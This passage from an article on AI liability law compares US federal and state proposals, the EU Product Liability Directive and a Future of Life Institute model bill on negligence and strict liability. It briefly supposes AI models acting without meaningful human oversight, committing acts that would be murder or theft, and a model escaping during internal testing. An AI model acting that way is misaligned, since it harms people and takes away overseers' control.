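| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | A federal regulator, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Approval before release |
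| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability to third parties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Strict liability for defective products |

SB 53's findings state that developers should take due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the law's main requirements concern disclosure. It covers catastrophic risks from misuse and from models that act without meaningful human oversight, including conduct that would be murder or theft if a person did it. The RAISE Act follows the same approach.

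These statutes may still affect negligence cases. As Weil explained to Filan, ignoring an official guideline is evidence of carelessness, and violating a binding safety requirement can establish it automatically. A plaintiff can also compare a developer's conduct with its published safety plan. Weil warns that judges sometimes read new regulations as replacing the right to sue, so legislators should state in the statute that this right remains. Another California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

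The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a federal proposal from January 2026, uses the language of negligence more directly. It would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce this requirement. But most victims of a catastrophe might never have used the model.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would be close to strict liability if victims did not have to prove carelessness. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Under all three proposals that Transformer describes, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would remain in force. The MONITOR Act goes furthest toward control in advance. Approval before release can stop a developer that could never pay for the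 harm, but the regulator would have to judge P without evidence from an accident.

The European directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also might not cover a model that escaped during internal testing, if the model had never been placed on the market.

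The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July that would apply strict liability to frontier developers and leave negligence claims available. Victims could bring class actions and would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. The bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability, so a developer could not pass the cost of a disaster to the businesses that use its models.
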